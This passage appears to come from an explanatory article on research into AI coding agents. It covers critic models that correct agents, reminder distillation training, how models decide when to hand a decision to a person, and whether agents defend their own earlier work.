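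The critic was also a stronger model than the agents it advised, so some of the gain may have come from it telling them what code to write. When each model criticised itself instead, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash still gained 6.2 points each on DeepSWE, although they used extra computation that the agents without a critic didn't get. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, gained at most 2.7 points from its own criticism. It solved no DeepSWE tasks with any critic, which suggests that some agents fail because they can't do the work.

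### When corrections do harm

Without its audits, Opera lost about two-thirds of its gain on Terminal-Bench and half on DeepSWE. On Terminal-Bench, the unaudited version did worse than all four competing critics. Mei and colleagues conclude that the audits filter out harmful advice. That is probably part of the explanation, but they removed both audits together. Removing the second audit also allowed the critic to close a note before the agent had solved the problem, which may explain some of the lost gain.

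More direct evidence of harm is that agents given a critic's notes sometimes failed tasks they had always solved without a critic. The stronger models turned more failures into successes than the weaker ones did, but they also failed more of the tasks they had been solving. Some of these changes would have happened by chance, since an agent that solves a task three times can still fail it on the fourth.

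The balance between the two depends on how often the agent succeeds by itself. If s is that share of tasks, r the share of failures that a critic rescues, and g the share of successes that it spoils, then

Net gain = (1 − s) × r − s × g

Suppose a critic turns 30% of an agent's failures into successes and 5% of its successes into failures. An agent that solves 30% of its tasks alone gains 21 − 1.5 = 19.5 percentage points. An agent that solves 75% alone gains only 7.5 − 3.75 = 3.75 points, and would gain nothing if the critic turned 10% of its successes into failures. A critic for a very capable agent therefore has to be right more often or intervene less often.

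The notes also provide a rare measurement of what happens after a correction. Qwen3.5-9B and Muse Glimmer 30B, a model from Meta, were about equally likely to edit their code within three turns of a note, so they would seem equally responsive if judged only by immediate edits. But Muse Glimmer eventually resolved most of its notes, while Qwen3.5-9B resolved only about half of those about misread requirements or faulty program logic.

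Every agent did better when the advice named a change to the code. When the advice only corrected how an agent had read an error message, the smallest model did better and the other three did slightly worse. These are only correlations, because the critic chose which advice to give. Still, a user who tells an agent that it has misunderstood an error will probably get better results by also saying what to change.

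Opera is better suited to repairing a plan than to ending one. About 80% of the notes to Qwen3.8-27B concerned how it was editing the code, and each note asks the agent to work the correction into its current plan instead of starting again. A few notes moved an agent off a dead end. One agent searched a large project about eight times with an option that its search program didn't support, while hiding the error messages that would have shown this. The critic gave it a working command. The agent ran the command word for word and found the right file on the next step.

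### Training with reminders that later disappear

A reviewer costs money on every task, so researchers have tried to build the reviewer's benefit into the model. In October 2026, Luo, Lai and colleagues published a method for this called On-Policy Reminder Distillation (*OPRD*). It trains the model on its own attempts ("on-policy") to match the output of another model, the teacher ("distillation").

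The model first attempts a programming task without help. If its code passes the tests, training makes the same steps more likely. If the code fails, software reviews the run and writes reminders. A global reminder, based on the failed tests, applies to the whole run. Other reminders point to a particular tool result that the model ignored or misread, and apply only to the model's next decision.

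The teacher is a copy of the same model that can see the reminders. It doesn't attempt the task again. Instead, it reads what the student wrote and calculates, for each token, how likely it would have been to write the same thing. Training then reduces the difference between the two:

Loss = average of D(student without reminders ‖ teacher with reminders)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. As a simplified example, suppose a command has just failed. The student gives a 70% chance to running it again and 30% to reading the error, while the teacher, having seen a reminder about the error, gives 20% and 80%. The divergence is

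0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.2) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 0.58

It falls to zero when the student is as likely as the teacher to read the error. The student never sees the reminder, so it has to learn to respond to the failed command itself.

Before this stage, the model learned from 8,000 successful programming runs and then from 2,000 examples of following reminders. The table shows the average share of tasks that Qwen3.5-4B solved on three benchmarks after each stage, always without reminders.

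| Training so far | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None of the three stages | 36.6% |
| Successful programming runs | 39.3% |
| Examples of following reminders | 41.6% |
| Reminder distillation | 47.9% |

The whole procedure added 11.3 points, 6.3 of them from distillation. On 200 other tasks, errors such as ignoring a tool's message or editing without evidence fell from 446 to 222. A larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, gained 11.5 points.

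It is hard to say how much of this came from the reminders, because the last stage also trained the model on its own successes. When the researchers gave those successes four times the weight of the reminders, the score dropped only from 47.9% to 46.3%. Training on the successes alone would show what the reminders add.

Luo and colleagues also inserted reminders while a small model was working and checked whether it then corrected or avoided the error. The original model did so 45.8% of the time. Training on programming runs raised this only to 49.3%, but the examples of following reminders raised it to 77.1%.

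The 77.1% comes from the model before distillation, so it doesn't show how well the finished agent responds to a correction. The researchers also filtered out reminders they could not verify, so the model practised following advice that was nearly always right. An agent trained this way might follow a user's mistaken advice just as readily. Adding false reminders to the test, and rewarding the model for rejecting them, would show whether it had learned to judge advice before following it.

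Mei and colleagues tried a similar idea with runs that their critic had guided. They removed the critic's notes, rewrote its diagnoses as the agent's own reasoning, and trained Qwen3.5-9B on the successful runs. Without a critic, the trained model solved 38.9% of tasks from projects it had not seen, up from 28.7%. Training on a stronger model's successful runs worked about as well on those tasks (39.5%) but reduced the score on Terminal-Bench from 23.6% to 7.9%. Training on the critic-guided runs barely changed that score.

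Both methods teach an agent to catch mistakes before anyone points them out, so users should have to correct it less often. Neither study tests whether the trained agent is better at changing course when a person tells it to.

### Teaching a model when to hand over

An agent that can't tell whether its plan is failing can still ask a person. In *Act or Escalate?* (April 2026), DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied when models hand off to a person, or "escalate."

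Suppose a wrong action costs R times as much as asking, and the agent has a chance p of being right. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R, and asking costs 1. The agent should hand over when

p < 1 − 1 ÷ R

If a mistake is four times as bad as stopping to ask, an agent should go ahead only when it is more than 75% sure of its plan. At 80%, it should go ahead. If a warning from a not very reliable user lowers its confidence to 73%, it should ask, even though the plan will probably still work.

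The researchers gave eight models real decisions that people had made, such as whether to approve a loan or label a comment as toxic. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or hand the decision to a person. The researchers also told it how accurate predictions were in similar cases. The models had very different thresholds for handing decisions over. Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-mini did so half the time when the stated accuracy was around 55%, while GPT-5-nano did so half the time at 91%. A model's size didn't predict whether it leaned toward acting or handing over.

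Telling a model that the penalty for a mistake was four times the penalty for asking did not always help. The table shows the share of decisions in which each model, given those penalties, chose correctly between acting and asking.

| Model | No help | Cost stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

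Training worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on answers that used the accuracy stated in the prompt to calculate the expected cost of acting, then compared it with the cost of asking. The model then made the right choice almost every time, including on film recommendations, which it had not seen in training. When the researchers removed the accuracy statement, the model made up a figure and its score dropped to about 84%. Even that score may overstate its judgment, because asking is nearly always right when the cost of a mistake is very high.

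So the model learned to apply the rule but not to judge its own chances, which is the harder part for an agent in the middle of a long task. When they weren't given an accuracy statement, most models in the study were overconfident. If an agent overestimates its chance of success by 20 points, a 75% threshold works like a 55% one, and the agent will continue with many plans it should have asked about. The decisions in the study also had no earlier work behind them, so the results can't show whether an agent becomes more reluctant to ask after it has put a lot of work into a plan.

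### Where the comparison breaks down

Several of the human techniques assume that people want to defend their own earlier decisions. A new manager can admit that a loan has gone bad, for example, because somebody else approved the loan. The evidence that agents have such a motive is weak. In the search experiment, the content of failed work affected most agents, but whether the work was their own made no detectable difference.

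If that result holds for longer tasks, a new agent would help by removing the failed history from the context rather than by removing responsibility. This is an inference, because no experiment has compared the two directly, but some results point the same way. Clearing older steps helped one small model, and some newer models continued another model's drift when they inherited its history. Unlike a new manager, who can read the whole file without having a mistake to defend, a new model that reads the whole log may pick up the same pattern.

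A fairly simple experiment would test the inference. Researchers would let an agent fail for a while, then have either the same model or a different one continue the task, with either the full history or a short summary. If the history is the problem, the summary should help both models about equally, and switching models but keeping the full history should help little. If responsibility matters, a different model should do better even with the full history, though the researchers would have to rule out that it was just better at programming.

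The inference is safer for failed searches than for finished answers, because Gemma 3 12B stuck to its own earlier answers and models favoured code from their own earlier turns. A separate reviewer might therefore have an advantage beyond a shorter context when deciding whether a design is sound.

Restarting an agent with a fresh context may discard the user's corrections and the only record of what has already failed, so the new agent could repeat the same failed attempts. It would be better to carry over the user's instructions word for word, along with a plain description of each failed attempt. Very small models were much less likely to repeat a failed action when they read a description of the failure instead of the exact call, so a short description may help the new agent learn from the mistake without copying it.
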